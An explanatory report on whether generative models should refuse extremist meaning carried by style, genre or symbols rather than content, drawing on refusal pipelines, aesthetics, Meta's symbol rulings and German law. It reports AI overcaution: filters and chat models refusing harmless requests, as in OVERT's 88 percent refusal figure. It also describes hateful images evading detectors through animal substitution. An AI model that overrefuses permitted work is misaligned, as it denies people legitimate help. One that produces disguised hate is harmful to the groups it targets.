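# Should generative models refuse harmful meaning carried by style rather than content?

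## The question and seven requests that test it

Generative models are computer programs that produce text, pictures or music from a request in ordinary language, such as "a lighthouse in a storm, in oils" or "a slow country song about my dog". The companies that run them forbid some kinds of work, such as hateful imagery and extremist propaganda. Most of these rules concern **content**, meaning what a work depicts, states or asks for, as far as a plain description can convey it. A song that calls for the murder of the neighbours breaks such a rule whatever it sounds like.

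Works also have a **style**, which is how they are made or sound, including their form, technique, typeface or instrumentation. In the first request above, the lighthouse is content and the oil paint is style. Some requests contain no hateful words and describe no harmful scene, but name a style that belongs to Nazi propaganda or to bands that play for neo-Nazi audiences. Should a model refuse them?

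Genres and symbols are closely related to style and raise the same difficulty. A **genre** is a category of works with shared conventions, such as drill, black metal or the propaganda poster. A **symbol** is a mark whose meaning rests on convention and can differ between groups. The swastika, for example, is a Nazi emblem to most Europeans but a sign of good fortune in a Hindu home. The worry about style, genre and symbol has some basis, since *Melodies of Malice* (Lopes, 2024) describes how extremists already make songs with commercial music generators. But a great many people use the same genres and symbols without meaning any harm.

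### Where a refusal can occur

A **refusal** occurs when a model or its filters decline to produce what the user asked for. The definition includes filters because the image generator is usually one of several programs that handle a request. *InGuard* (2026), a paper on the safety of image generators, describes the conventional arrangement as an outer guardrail. A classifier (here, a program that sorts inputs into permitted and forbidden) checks the text prompt before generation begins. An **output classifier** then checks the finished image before the user receives it.

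Commercial systems have more steps than this. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) is the safety document for an image generator inside ChatGPT. In that system, the chat model handles the request first and can decline to call the image generator. If it calls the generator, text and image classifiers check the prompt and can block it. After the image is generated, it is checked by more classifiers and by a second model that OpenAI trained to reason about its content policies, and either can withhold the image. The later *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes roughly the same sequence, with language-model checks before the generator and a single monitor that checks both the generator's inputs and its outputs.

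These refusals can look alike from outside, though developers sometimes learn at which stage a filter stopped the request. *API Issue*, a complaint on OpenAI's user forum, reproduces an error message that gives the stage as "output". The stage matters because a prompt filter checks the user's words before there is a picture, while a filter that receives only the finished picture can't use those words. A watercolour requested "in the manner of Hitler" may show nothing except mountains. Music is harder still to check. The *Sora 2 System Card* lists prompts, video frames, scene descriptions and audio transcripts among the things OpenAI checks for its video generator, but a tune without singing produces no transcript.

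Developers can also act before anyone types a request. Google DeepMind's *Lyria 3* (2026), the documentation for a music generator, lists filtering the training data, fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and reinforcement learning from feedback, alongside filters in the finished product. If a developer kept every white-power record out of the training data, the model might never need to refuse to imitate one, because it would imitate them poorly and give the user a bland march without explaining why.

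The system around an image model can greatly affect how often requests are refused. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which tests how often image generators refuse harmless prompts, sent the same prompts to OpenAI's DALL-E 3 directly through the developers' interface and through a ChatGPT page. On harmless prompts that touched on individuals' privacy, the direct route refused 7.5 percent and the ChatGPT route 88 percent. The image model had the same name on both routes, so it is often imprecise to say that "the model refused".

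### Two kinds of error

**Overblocking** is refusing requests that a correct reading of the policy would allow, and **underblocking** is fulfilling requests that a correct reading would refuse. Both are errors in applying the policy, whether or not the policy is a good one. If a company bans every swastika without exception, refusing a Hindu family's greeting card that includes one is not overblocking, and any objection has to be to the policy itself.

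OpenAI's 2025 figures suggest how reducing one kind of error can increase the other. The company replayed thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to defeat the safeguards, first with only the prompt and output filters and then with the chat model's own refusals added. Adding the refusals raised the score for avoiding forbidden images from 0.955 to 0.971 but lowered the score for not refusing permitted requests from 0.941 to 0.856. On prompts that reflected everyday use, it lowered the latter score only from 0.996 to 0.993. Mistaken refusals increased mainly on prompts near the boundary, where requests with a suspect style tend to lie.

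Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern across five systems. Those that stopped more harmful prompts also refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). This result describes systems from early 2025, and the tradeoff is not inevitable, since a more accurate filter can stop more harmful prompts while refusing fewer harmless ones.

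A cautious system may also miss a lot of harmful material. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared automated moderation tools with human judgements of 1,500 generated images. The tools had high precision but low recall, meaning that what they flagged was usually harmful, but they missed a great deal of harmful material. Published results can also cover only one kind of error, such as harmful images let through, and omit the other, innocent requests blocked. For Images 2.5, OpenAI reports that no forbidden image got past the safeguards in the extremism category, against 2.56 percent for the previous version. The percentages are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts, in which case the improvement would amount to a single image. OpenAI designed every prompt in the test to elicit a violation, so the result doesn't show how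 many innocent requests the safeguards stop.

Besides refusing or complying, a model can choose **partial compliance**, which means producing the work but leaving out or changing the objectionable element. *Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music* (Casini, Cros Vila and colleagues, 2025) examined about 102,000 songs that people made in 2024 on the music services Suno and Udio. When a user named a real musician, Suno blocked the name, while Udio replaced it with generic descriptive tags. Udio's response looks more helpful, but a user who does not notice the substitution may think the system has done as asked.

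### The seven requests

Arguments about style go astray quickly when each side has a different example in mind. These seven cover the main cases:

1. The wordless march: an instrumental march in the manner of a neo-Nazi band.
2. The poster picnic: a family picnic painted as a Third Reich poster.
3. The neon landscape: a synthwave landscape in neon colours, with a black sun.
4. The drill verse: a verse about a feud, written for a fictional character.
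5. The Alpine watercolour: a mountain scene in the manner of Adolf Hitler.
6. The Diwali card: a greeting card for the Hindu festival of lights, with a swastika.
7. The cheerful song: a bright pop song whose lyrics demand the expulsion of a minority.

The wordless march is the purest case, because it has no lyrics and depicts nothing. Neo-Nazi bands do not share one sound. ArtsHub's *How AI music has become a common fixture of far-right hate* mentions the white-power concerts of the 1970s under the name Rock Against Communism, and later far-right borrowings from neo-folk, black metal and hip hop. Without the words, there may be little to recognise. GNET's *Fashwave* (2021), an article from a research network on extremism and technology, says that many tracks in this far-right offshoot of retro electronic music are instrumentals, which makes them hard to tell from other genres. The request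 is also for a new tune, whereas the melody of the *Horst-Wessel-Lied*, the Nazi Party anthem that Germany and Austria ban, has become a symbol in its own right.

The poster picnic shows a family eating outdoors, with no slogan or emblem, so anything offensive must come from the composition, colouring, idealised bodies and lettering. The neon landscape combines a style with a symbol. Synthwave is electronic music that recalls the 1980s, and its usual imagery of glowing grids and sunsets is harmless. The black sun, or Sonnenrad, is a wheel-shaped emblem that white supremacists use, and another GNET article describes fashwave artwork that sets such emblems among neon lights and pastel colours. But "a black sun" can also describe an eclipse, which may be what the user wanted.

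Drill is a kind of rap, first from Chicago and then from London, whose lyrics often deal with street violence and rivalry. This request has some rough content, since a feud involves enmity and perhaps threats. But OpenAI's 2025 image policy generally allows violence in fictional settings, and a policy for lyrics could do the same. Under such a policy, if a model refused to write about the feud in a drill song but would write about it in a country ballad, the genre must be the reason.

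The request for an Alpine watercolour names Hitler, who painted watercolours as a young man. A competent imitation of his paintings need not look different from the work of any other amateur of the period. Any objection would be to the association with him and to what a user might want with the picture.

The Diwali card poses the opposite problem, because the mark that triggers a filter is innocent. In *CuRSE-Bench*, Jang, Son and colleagues (2026) propose treating harm as a property of an image and a culture together. They built over 10,000 prompts for scenes that look ordinary to most people but carry a hostile meaning in one region, then had language models score them with and without instructions to judge from that region's point of view. Without the instructions, the scores were 0.82 points lower on a ten-point scale. The card differs from these prompts because it is harmless but could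 pass for hostile, and a judge with no cultural information is badly placed to assess either.

The cheerful song is the contrast case, with objectionable content in an innocent style. Suno's custom mode has one box for lyrics and another for a description of the style. Everything objectionable about the cheerful song goes into the lyrics box, which stays empty for the wordless march.

Filters can also miss hateful content when it looks pleasant. Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *AnimalFarm*, asked image generators for racist and antisemitic scenes with cats, rabbits and other characters in place of people. The systems produced an image for 92.1 percent of the queries, and human annotators judged 95.9 percent of those images hateful. The best of five detectors recognised only 73.9 percent of 4,370 such images. In one pair of pictures, an older detector's hatefulness score fell from 0.734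 to 0.342 when a cat replaced the human, though Chu and colleagues chose that pair because the detector had failed on it. The parallel with the song is not exact, since replacing a man with a cat changes what a picture depicts as well as its tone. But it suggests that a system too attentive to style will make mistakes in both directions, such as blocking the picnic while allowing the song.

### Neighbouring questions

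This report does not cover requests for dangerous material that are worded as poems, because the harm is still in the content. Cheng and colleagues likewise exclude disguised prompts from their study of wrongful refusals.

Copyright concerns are easy to confuse with concerns about harmful style. Many refusals to imitate an artist protect the artist's livelihood and have nothing to do with extremism. OpenAI's 2025 image generator refused requests in the style of a living artist, after artists expressed concern about imitation. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* describes the rule as a block on artists' names that left the styles of whole studios available. Google's music generator, *Lyria 3 Pro*, partially complies with requests to imitate a musician. It treats the musician's name as broad inspiration and checks the result against existing recordings and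 other content.

The two motives can produce the same refusal. Hitler died in 1945, so a rule about living artists would not block the Alpine watercolour, but a general block on artists' names could, for reasons unconnected with Nazism. For the same reason, a test that uses the wordless march should not name a real band.

### Three possible answers

One answer is to refuse whenever a style, genre or symbol has an extremist association. This rule would block the march, the picnic, the neon landscape and the watercolour, but also the Diwali card. It would block the drill verse only if it treated an association with gang violence the same way. The rule requires someone to draw up a list of suspect associations, but no judgement about the particular user.

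Another answer is never to refuse for style alone. The system would check only whether the content breaks a rule, so it would refuse the cheerful song and allow the march and the picnic. Symbols are hard to classify under this answer. A black sun in a landscape is something the picture depicts, which makes it content by the definition above, but its menace comes from convention rather than its shape. Those who hold this view must decide whether it covers symbols.

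The third answer is to judge by **contextual cues**, meaning anything besides the ambiguous element that indicates how the user means it, such as a slogan, a target or a stated purpose. The word "Diwali" is a strong cue, and a slogan about racial purity under the picnic would be another. OpenAI moved this way in 2025, when it replaced blanket refusals in sensitive areas with what Joanne Jang's *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025) calls a more precise approach. But the wordless march offers hardly any cue beyond the mention of the band, and a rule based on context still needs a default for requests with too few cues.

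## Whether style can be separated from content

All three answers assume that a request can be divided into what the work depicts or states and how it is made. Rules that check only content need this division to exclude style, and rules that block suspect styles need it to identify them. A request for "a lighthouse in a storm, in oils" is easy to divide. Critics and philosophers of art have long disputed whether the division holds in general, and engineers have since tried to build it into software.

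### Sontag's objection

The American critic Susan Sontag made a well-known attack on the division between style and content in *On Style* (1965). She observed that hardly any critic of the time would defend the division in theory, yet most still used it when discussing particular books. They would defend a novel as good although crudely written, or treat an elaborate style as a kind of insincerity.

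Sontag thought the habit of separating style from content rested on the idea that style is decoration. She found this idea in Walt Whitman's 1855 preface to *Leaves of Grass*, where he promised to let nothing hang between himself and his readers, "not the richest curtains". Sontag replied that every work has a style, so an artist cannot remove it to show the bare content. This includes Albert Camus's novel *The Stranger*, despite its flat, impersonal prose. Following Jean-Paul Sartre, she argued that the flatness conveys the narrator's view of the world as a run of absurd, accidental moments. If someone retold the same events in warm, flowing sentences, a plain description of the plot would stay the same, but that view of the world would be lost. On this account, a filter that works from a plain description checks only part of what an audience takes in.

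Sontag allowed one exception that matters a good deal for generative models. She used the word "stylization" for works whose makers deliberately separate subject from manner and contrast them. Her example was the films that Josef von Sternberg made with Marlene Dietrich in the 1930s. She saw them as exercises in style, with an ironic attitude that his earlier films lacked. A prompt of the form "X in the style of Y" also has separate places for subject and manner. The person who asks for the poster picnic has picked a subject and a manner that do not belong together, and could change either. So the division that Sontag rejected for most novels is often real enough in a request, though less so in the finished picture, where the viewer sees the family and the manner together.

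Sontag's essay offers little support for refusing on grounds of style. Jean Genet seems in his novels to ask readers to approve of cruelty and murder, but Sontag held that as works of art the novels advocate nothing, and that moral approval of what a work "says" is beside the point. She added that the autonomy of art "does not rule out consideration of the effect or impact or function of art". If a company makes pictures for millions of strangers, its content policy is mostly about effect and function. About ten years later, in the Salmagundi interview *Women, The Arts, & The Politics of Culture*, Sontag described "Fascinating Fascism", her recent essay on the Nazi-era film-maker Leni Riefenstahl, as a study of the content implicit in certain ideas of form.

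### Goodman's account

Sontag called style "the principle of decision in a work of art", which is too broad to base a rule on. The philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed a narrower test in "The Status of Style" (1975), quoted in Language Lore's *Style Reconceived Toward a Global Theory* (2012). A property belongs to a work's style only if it helps tie the work to a particular artist, period, region or school rather than others. It can be a property of the structure the work displays, the statement it makes or the feeling it conveys, so a work's content can be part of its style. Someone who asks for a poem in the manner of the First World War poet Wilfred Owen expects trenches as well as half-rhymes. The trenches would count only as content if style meant just manner, but by Goodman's test they are also stylistic because they help mark the poem as Owen's.

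The same is true of the poster picnic. The user mentions only a family and a picnic, but Third Reich posters had typical subjects as well as typical lettering, so a faithful imitation may include fair-haired children and a father with a military bearing. A request for a style can therefore be a request for content that the user never spelled out. Policy writers also can't look up which features count as style, because Language Lore adds that there is no fixed catalogue of stylistic traits and no procedure for discovering them.

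Goodman's test ties style to origin. So does an encyclopedia entry called *Style* (2011), which describes how Renaissance editors learned to date classical texts and expose forgeries from changes in the language. That method works when writers cannot help sounding like their own time, but a model can now generate a poster that looks as if it came from Berlin in 1936. The style of an original poster is good evidence of who made it and for what cause, while the style of a generated one is mainly evidence of what the user typed.

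Goodman also explained how a work can refer to its own features, which he called exemplification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman’s Aesthetics* (2005) gives the example of a tailor's swatch, which is a sample of the cloth's colour and texture but not of its size or shape. Goodman's formula for exemplification is "possession plus reference", because the swatch both has the colour and refers to it. The customs of tailoring determine which features it refers to. Goodman used the term expression for cases where the work has the feature only metaphorically, as when a painting is sad.

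An illustrator who likes bold shapes but has forgotten where they come from might paint a picnic that has the features of a Third Reich poster without referring to them. If a textbook on propaganda printed the same picture as a sample of the style, the picture would refer to those features. Neither use is a recommendation, just as showing someone a blue swatch is not a recommendation to wear blue.

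Goodman relied on the rules of a symbol system, such as the customs of tailoring, to explain how a work comes to refer to some of its features and not others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that such rules may never be fine-grained enough, and that artists seem to secure reference through the particular circumstances in which they work. If that objection is right, it poses a problem for any model that has to decide from a single line of text, because the line leaves out most of those circumstances.

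### Style as a matrix of numbers

*A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015) gave a definition of style that a computer could calculate. This definition launched neural style transfer, the technique of redrawing one picture in the manner of another. Gatys and colleagues started from an existing neural network trained to recognise objects. Each layer is a set of filters, and each filter responds to some feature wherever it occurs in the picture. The response of filter i at position k is written F_ik. In the higher layers, these responses record which objects are present and how they are arranged, so Gatys and colleagues used them as the measure of content.

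For style they discarded the positions and kept a record of which filters respond together:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik} F_{jk}$$

Each entry of this matrix is the product of the responses of filters i and j at each position, summed over all positions. *Exploring the Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2016) describes the entry as how often the two features appear together, although strong responses also count for more than weak ones.

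Suppose a layer has just two filters, one for thick strokes and one for red, and a picture has four patches. (Real filters seldom have such tidy names.) Here are three pictures:

| Picture | Thick strokes, by patch | Red, by patch | G₁₁ | G₂₂ | G₁₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 0, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 1 | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 0, 1, 0, 3 | 1, 0, 0, 2 | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 3, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 0, 1 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

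For picture A, G₁₂ is 3×2 + 0×0 + 1×0 + 0×1 = 6. Picture B has the same four patches in a different order, so its matrix is identical and its style difference from A is zero. Its content difference from A (half the sum of the squared differences between responses) is 11. Picture C has the same strokes as A and the same amount of red, but the red never falls on a thick stroke. Its G₁₂ is therefore 0, and its style difference from A is about 0.28 on the scale that Gatys and colleagues used. Its content difference from A is 4. By these measures, B is closer to A than C is in style but farther from A in content.

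To transfer a style, the program starts with an image of random noise and adjusts it step by step until the image's high-layer responses approach those of a photograph and its matrices from several layers approach those of a painting. Gatys and colleagues turned a photograph of the Tübingen riverfront into versions after Turner, van Gogh, Munch, Picasso and Kandinsky. The buildings stay in place, and the colours and brushwork come from the painting.

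The matrix captures texture, colour and brushwork well, but it leaves out the overall arrangement of the picture, which the method treats as content. That is a serious omission for propaganda posters, since the low viewpoint and the grouping of the figures are much of what people recognise in them. Gatys and colleagues concede that content and style "cannot be completely disentangled", because usually no picture matches both targets exactly, and the operator has to choose how much weight to give each one. The operator also chooses how many layers to include, and with more layers, larger structures in the painting count as style.

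The matrix does not record reference, allegiance or irony, because every number in it is calculated from the picture alone. An original poster from the 1930s and an exact reproduction in an exhibition about propaganda have the same matrix. A parody that copied the paintwork closely and changed the caption would have nearly the same one. A classifier could learn to connect certain matrices with certain periods, and Gatys and colleagues conjectured that their measure might help to sort artworks in this way. But people would have to supply the labels, and nobody could tell from the label "Germany, 1930s" whether the user admires the regime.

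Most current image generators learn from pictures with accompanying text and do not compute this matrix when someone asks for a style. They process words for a style the same way as words for a subject. Given "a family picnic as a Third Reich poster", the model draws on the visual features that went with each phrase in its training data, so the picture may include eagles and banners as well as the poster's colours. Users can also set a style with a reference picture or a small add-on trained on examples, and the subjects of those examples can appear in the result. The same mixing complicates concept erasure, which alters a trained model so that it can no longer produce a given object, person or style. In music, Suno has separate boxes for lyrics and style but combines them in a single song.

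### From meaning to policy

The accounts of Sontag and Goodman support a short argument against any rule that checks content alone:

1. A policy should turn on what an output conveys.
2. Style contributes to what an output conveys.
3. So no policy can ignore style altogether.

"Conveys" here covers whatever an informed audience would take from the work, including its tone and attitude.

The cheerful song is a good reason to accept the premise that policies should depend on what an output conveys. Its tune and production could belong to many harmless pop songs, so a filter for suspect sounds would miss it. The song is objectionable because it calls for the expulsion of a minority, and it would still do so in any other arrangement. The poster picnic is a less clear case. Even if the picture conveyed nothing hateful, an extremist group could adopt it as a banner, and a company might reasonably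 care about that use. Other policies, such as those that protect living artists from imitation, have little to do with messages. The premise is most convincing for rules against hateful or extremist expression, though even there a company may also want to consider likely uses.

The easiest way to test whether style adds meaning is to keep the scene the same and change only the style. For example, a family picnic on a hillside could be drawn as a children's-book watercolour or as a Third Reich poster. A viewer who knows real Third Reich posters will find something in the poster that is missing from the watercolour. The Forward's *The Terrible Beauty of Nazi Aesthetics* argues that the regime's art was part of its message as well as a means of delivering it, and names redemption and monumentality as the ideas it expressed. A picnic drawn in that style may well express some of the same ideas.

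But the Forward's argument concerns works that the regime commissioned for its own ends, so it doesn't show that the style carries the ideology into every other work. A picture of a family eating egg sandwiches with the solemnity of a party rally could make the original posters look ridiculous, which is the kind of irony that Sontag's notion of stylization allows for. For Goodman, what a work exemplifies depends on established use, and a viewer who has never seen such a poster may see only a picnic. Dog whistles also rely on differences between audiences, since they have an innocent meaning for most people and a second one for a chosen group. The picnic example is therefore consistent with the premise, but the premise doesn't settle what the style conveys or to whom.

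A style can change what a work conveys without changing whether a policy should allow it. In the cheerful song, the bright pop makes expulsion sound pleasant. It could also be a sign of satire, since comic songwriters have long set monstrous words to jolly tunes. But unless the song is satire, its lyrics would break a rule against hate in any musical style.

The conclusion is correct but modest. The slogan "Healthy soil, healthy children" would suit a seed company if the picnic were drawn as a cartoon, but if it were drawn as a Third Reich poster, the same words would recall the Nazi slogan of blood and soil. A filter that checked only the words and the scene would treat the two pictures alike and misread one of them. Yet someone who thinks a model should never refuse for style *alone* can accept all of this, because they can hold that style affects how to read the slogan but is never enough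 by itself to justify refusal.

Every style contributes to meaning, so that contribution alone can't justify a refusal. Oil paint adds something to the meaning of a lighthouse picture, but nobody would refuse the request for that reason. Style can also count in the user's favour, as when an absurdly heroic manner makes it plain that a picnic scene is a joke. To justify refusing, a company would have to show that the output promotes something its policy forbids, and doesn't just resemble it or serve as a sample of it. It would also have to show that refusing prevents enough harm to warrant blocking the innocent requests that the same rule would stop.

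The cheerful song's lyrics are enough to show what it promotes, whatever its style. The poster picnic has no slogan or stated purpose, so its style is the only evidence of what it promotes, and that style is compatible with both homage and mockery. The wordless march doesn't even have a scene to interpret, so the case for refusing it would have to rest on facts about how listeners interpret such music and what they do with it, which no theory of style can supply.

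## Symbols whose meaning depends on context

Governments and companies keep lists of suspect symbols, but there is no official list of what listeners hear in a march. Judges and moderators still have to decide what a listed symbol means on a particular shirt or poster. Their decisions are a useful guide to interpreting ambiguous symbols, but nearly all of them concern works that were already published, while a generative model has to decide before the work exists.

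### How marks gain, lose and share meanings

The word "swastika" comes from a Sanskrit term for well-being. Hindus draw the mark on doorsteps and in new account books, particularly around Diwali, and Buddhists put it on statues of the Buddha. In the early twentieth century many Europeans and Americans treated it as a lucky charm, and the Danish brewer Carlsberg used it as a trademark. After the Nazi Party adopted it in 1920, people in the West gradually stopped using it as a lucky charm, and Carlsberg gave up its trademark. The religious meaning survived in Asia and among Asian families elsewhere. The swastika therefore has both a religious and a Nazi meaning today, and knowing which community a picture comes from usually helps a great deal in telling which one is meant.

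The same knowledge helps much less with the Kolovrat, a wheel of hooked spokes named after a Slavic word for a spinning wheel. The Oversight Board's *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* (2025), a ruling by the body that reviews moderation on Facebook and Instagram, describes it as a type of swastika that neo-Nazis and some neo-pagans use. Both groups live in the same countries and speak the same languages.

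The Odal rune is a letter of the runic alphabet, which many parts of Europe used before the Latin alphabet replaced it. Its name means inherited land. The Nazis appropriated it, and white supremacists now use it to symbolize their ideas about an "Aryan race". A student of runes and a white supremacist could describe the letter in much the same words, since both might associate it with ancestral land.

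The black sun is a wheel with twelve bent rays, copied from a floor ornament in Wewelsburg, a German castle that Heinrich Himmler turned into a centre for the SS. People began to call this design the black sun only decades after the war, although its admirers cite similar wheels on some early medieval brooches as proof of an ancient tradition.

New meanings can also appear quickly. Cohen Montemayor (2025), in *Policy Advisory Opinion 2025-02-13*, described the inverted red triangle on behalf of CyberWell, a group that campaigns against antisemitism online. In Nazi concentration camps the triangle marked political prisoners. Since October 2023 Hamas has used it in videos to mark targets, and some of its supporters post it in comments. Other people use it to express support for Palestinians, or to point at something. Someone compiling a list of hate symbols in the summer of 2023 would have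 had little reason to include it.

Even an up-to-date list can identify only the symbol, not what someone means by it. The domestic intelligence service of the German state of Hesse warns that lay people often find it hard to judge whether someone is using a symbol to express far-right views (Landesamt für Verfassungsschutz Hessen, 2022).

### Three posts on Instagram

Meta, which owns Instagram, removes posts that glorify, support or represent Nazism, white supremacy, white nationalism or white separatism. Its *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* policy allows users to report on, neutrally discuss or condemn these ideologies if they make their intent clear. If the intent is unclear, Meta removes the post by default.

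Meta told the Oversight Board that it sorts the symbols of banned organisations and ideologies into three groups:

| Group | Default | A symbol posted with no context or caption |
|---|---|---|
| Notorious emblems that banned groups use heavily (a very short list) | Breaks the rules | Removal, plus a strike if the symbol is the main subject |
| Symbols that appear mostly in connection with banned groups or ideologies, such as the Kolovrat (a much longer list) | Breaks the rules, outside permitted discussion | Removal without a strike |
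| Symbols that also have common harmless uses, such as the Odal rune (a very short list) | Allowed, unless specialists find a hateful context | Removal without a strike |

In all three groups, Meta removes a post that uses the symbol to glorify, support or represent a banned group or ideology, and gives the user a strike, which is a mark against their account. The last column is harsher than the default for the Odal rune would suggest. Meta generally allows the rune, but can still remove a picture of it posted without explanation.

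In November 2024 Meta referred three posts to the Board, which ruled on them in June 2025. One was a set of selfies from Germany in which a woman wore an iron cross with a swastika and a T-shirt showing an AK-47 and the words "Defend Europe" in Fraktur, an old German style of type. Her caption included the Odal rune, the hashtag #DefendEurope, a flexed bicep, hearts, and characters arranged to look like a rifle.

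The Oversight Board agreed with Meta that this post glorified white supremacy. The iron cross was a German military medal to which the Nazis added a swastika, and neo-Nazis later adopted it. White supremacists and anti-migrant groups with links to violence use the slogan, and people sometimes associate the typeface with Nazis. The caption put the rune beside a gun and hearts. The Board conceded that each signal might not break the rules on its own, but held that together they amounted to explicit glorification. The swastika on the medal makes this case easier than the Board's reasoning implies, because without it the judgement would have rested on a slogan, a rune, a gun and a typeface that also appears on newspaper mastheads.

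The Odal rune appeared again in a post that stayed up, which showed drawings of the rune wrapped around a sword and a quotation about blood and fate from Ernst Jünger, a German soldier and nationalist writer who criticised the Nazi party. The caption gave some of the rune's early history but omitted its Nazi use. It called the rune a symbol of "heritage, homeland, and family" and offered prints for sale. About 25,000 people had seen the post, far more than had seen the other two posts.

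Meta found the Jünger quotation harder to assess, but saw no clear sign that the rune referred to Nazism. The Oversight Board agreed, since the caption seemed neutral, the quotation glorified no hateful ideology, and a sword was only one indicator of violence. But someone hoping to sell prints to white nationalists could have written the same caption, and might well have left out the same years. Cohen Montemayor suspected the post of distorting history, but distinguished it from the other two because it didn't call for action. If Meta had removed the post on suspicion, it would have had to treat honest sellers of runic art the same way.

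The Kolovrat post divided the Oversight Board. It dated from 2016 and fewer than 100 people had seen it. The image showed a blonde woman whose scarf covered the lower half of her face, with the words "Slavic Army" and a Kolovrat superimposed on it. The user expressed pride in being Slavic, called the Kolovrat a symbol of faith, war, peace, hate and love, hoped their "people will wake up" and promised to follow "their dreams to the death". Meta removed the post as a reference to white nationalism. A majority of the Board upheld the removal, but on the ground that the post glorified white nationalism, and thought readers might take it as a call to violence.

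The minority rejected any automatic link between Slavic pride and white nationalism, since the phrase also has cultural and historical meanings. They thought the post might have been permitted as political discussion, saw no direct risk of imminent violence, and pointed out that Meta could have stopped recommending the post instead of deleting it. The minority's doubts seem well founded, because the majority used the Kolovrat and the talk of pride and armies to give each other a racist meaning. "Defend Europe", by contrast, had a record of use by violent groups that didn't depend on anything else in the picture.

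The ruling also exposed weaknesses in the lists. Meta continuously updates the long list that includes the Kolovrat, but it had never systematically audited the list of notorious emblems or the list of symbols with common harmless uses. Nor did it collect detailed enough data to show how often it removed harmless posts. The Oversight Board made four recommendations:

1. Publish the internal definition of "references" to banned groups and ideologies, which is broader than the public one.
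2. Set up an evidence-based process for assigning symbols to groups, and audit all the lists periodically.
3. Automatically flag sudden increases in removals that suggest a symbol is catching a lot of harmless posts.
4. Explain publicly how Meta creates and enforces the lists, including when it gives strikes.

In *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025), Meta accepted the proposal to publish the definition and promised to study the other three recommendations. The company said it already had a system for detecting when its banks of known forbidden images matched harmless posts. Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026) introduces Meta's next progress report, whose appendix lists all four recommendations as still in progress.

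Two other Meta rules show why the choice of contextual cues matters. The Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", can express praise or ordinary mourning. Meta has told its reviewers to remove a post that applies the word to a dead member of a banned group if the post also shows a weapon, expresses an intention to carry one or refers to a listed attack, with exceptions for news, neutral discussion and condemnation. The company's newer rule on the word "antifa" uses much vaguer cues. According to The Intercept's *Facebook and Instagram Tighten Censorship Rules for Saying “Antifa”* (2026), they include military language and references to historic wars, so a post that compared today's antifascists with those of the Second World War could break the rule. CyberWell's proposal for the red triangle has a similar fault, because it would remove the triangle from any post about the war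 between Israel and Hamas, the very subject on which people who support Palestinians but not Hamas would use it.

### Section 86a of the German Criminal Code

German law treats some of the same marks differently. Section 86a makes it a crime to spread the symbols of certain banned organisations or use them publicly, with a maximum penalty of three years in prison, according to bpb, the federal agency for civic education. The symbols include flags, badges, uniforms, slogans and greetings. Trips-Hebert (2021) surveyed the case law for the German parliament in *Das strafbare Verwenden von Kennzeichen verfassungswidriger und terroristischer Organisationen*, and reports that police recorded 15,275 propaganda offences under this section and the neighbouring one in 2020. That was about a third of all politically motivated crimes.

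Prosecutors do not have to show that the accused approved of the organisation. According to the explanatory notes in Deutscher Bundestag's *Drucksache 18/8089* (2018), the ban is meant to prevent banned organisations from reviving, stop the public from growing used to their symbols, and deny followers a means of bonding. Someone who displays a swastika as a joke can make the public more used to it without being a Nazi.

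Trips-Hebert explains that the ban is also limited to symbols that stand for a particular banned organisation, so evoking Nazi ideas is not enough. For example, West Germany banned its branch of the communist youth organisation FDJ in the 1950s, but the ban did not cover the East German organisation of the same name. By this reasoning, the poster picnic would fall outside section 86a, because a way of painting families is not an organisation's emblem.

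The section does cover marks that people could easily mistake for a forbidden one. In BGH (2002), the Federal Court of Justice judged the resemblance as it would appear to someone who has no special knowledge and doesn't look closely, and held that the forbidden symbol need not be well known. The American rock band Kiss has used a different logo in Germany since the 1980s because the last two letters of its usual logo look like SS runes. According to Trips-Hebert, a Berlin court decided in 2016 that the letters in the usual logo were different enough from the runes to be legal.

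Courts also allow a forbidden symbol if the work plainly opposes the organisation behind it. Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Kennzeichen verfassungswidriger Organisationen* (2025), a briefing from parliament's research service, explains that viewers must recognise the opposition at once. It isn't enough for opposition to be the most likely reading. Crossed-out swastikas and swastikas being thrown into a rubbish bin passed this test. A drawing that combined a swastika with the flag of the European Union failed. A cartoon in which a soldier with Israeli insignia saw a soldier with a swastika armband in his reflection also failed, because viewers would need time to work out the point. Legal commentators conclude that irony and elaborate metaphor may fail too.

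A separate exception covers civic education, art, science, research, teaching, reporting on current or historical events, and similar purposes. In practice, it covered films for years before it covered video games. In August 2018 the German games industry association, game (2018), announced that the ratings body USK could now consider the exception for each game that contained forbidden symbols. After years of lobbying by the association, the youth protection authorities of the German states had adopted a new interpretation of the law, which parliament had not changed.

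According to BzKJ, the federal agency for the protection of young people in the media, artistic interests are weighed case by case against the interests that section 86a protects, so games did not gain a general permission to show these symbols. USK (2022) now gives the symbols their own chapter in its rating criteria. In an early test, USK refused a rating to the uncensored version of *Post Scriptum: The Bloody Seventh*, a multiplayer shooting game with swastikas and SS runes. USK had not given its reasons, but the magazine GameStar inferred that it refused because a game devoted to shooting other players offered no real engagement with Nazism.

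The German approach has critics. *Signs and Symbols* (2023), a Verfassungsblog column about the section published after a dispute over the slogan "From the River to the Sea", called the section "interesting and strange and disturbing". A test based on which organisation a sign belongs to is little help when several groups and many unaffiliated people use the same words.

### From finished posts to requests

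Instagram's moderators see a picture together with its caption, hashtags and account. A generative model receives a request before most of these exist. The artist who drew the rune and sword might have typed only "an Odal rune wrapped around a sword". The neutral caption that helped save the post would have come later, and a caption about a race war could have come instead. The model would have to predict what people who send such a request usually do with the picture, and it would rarely get feedback on whether the prediction was right.

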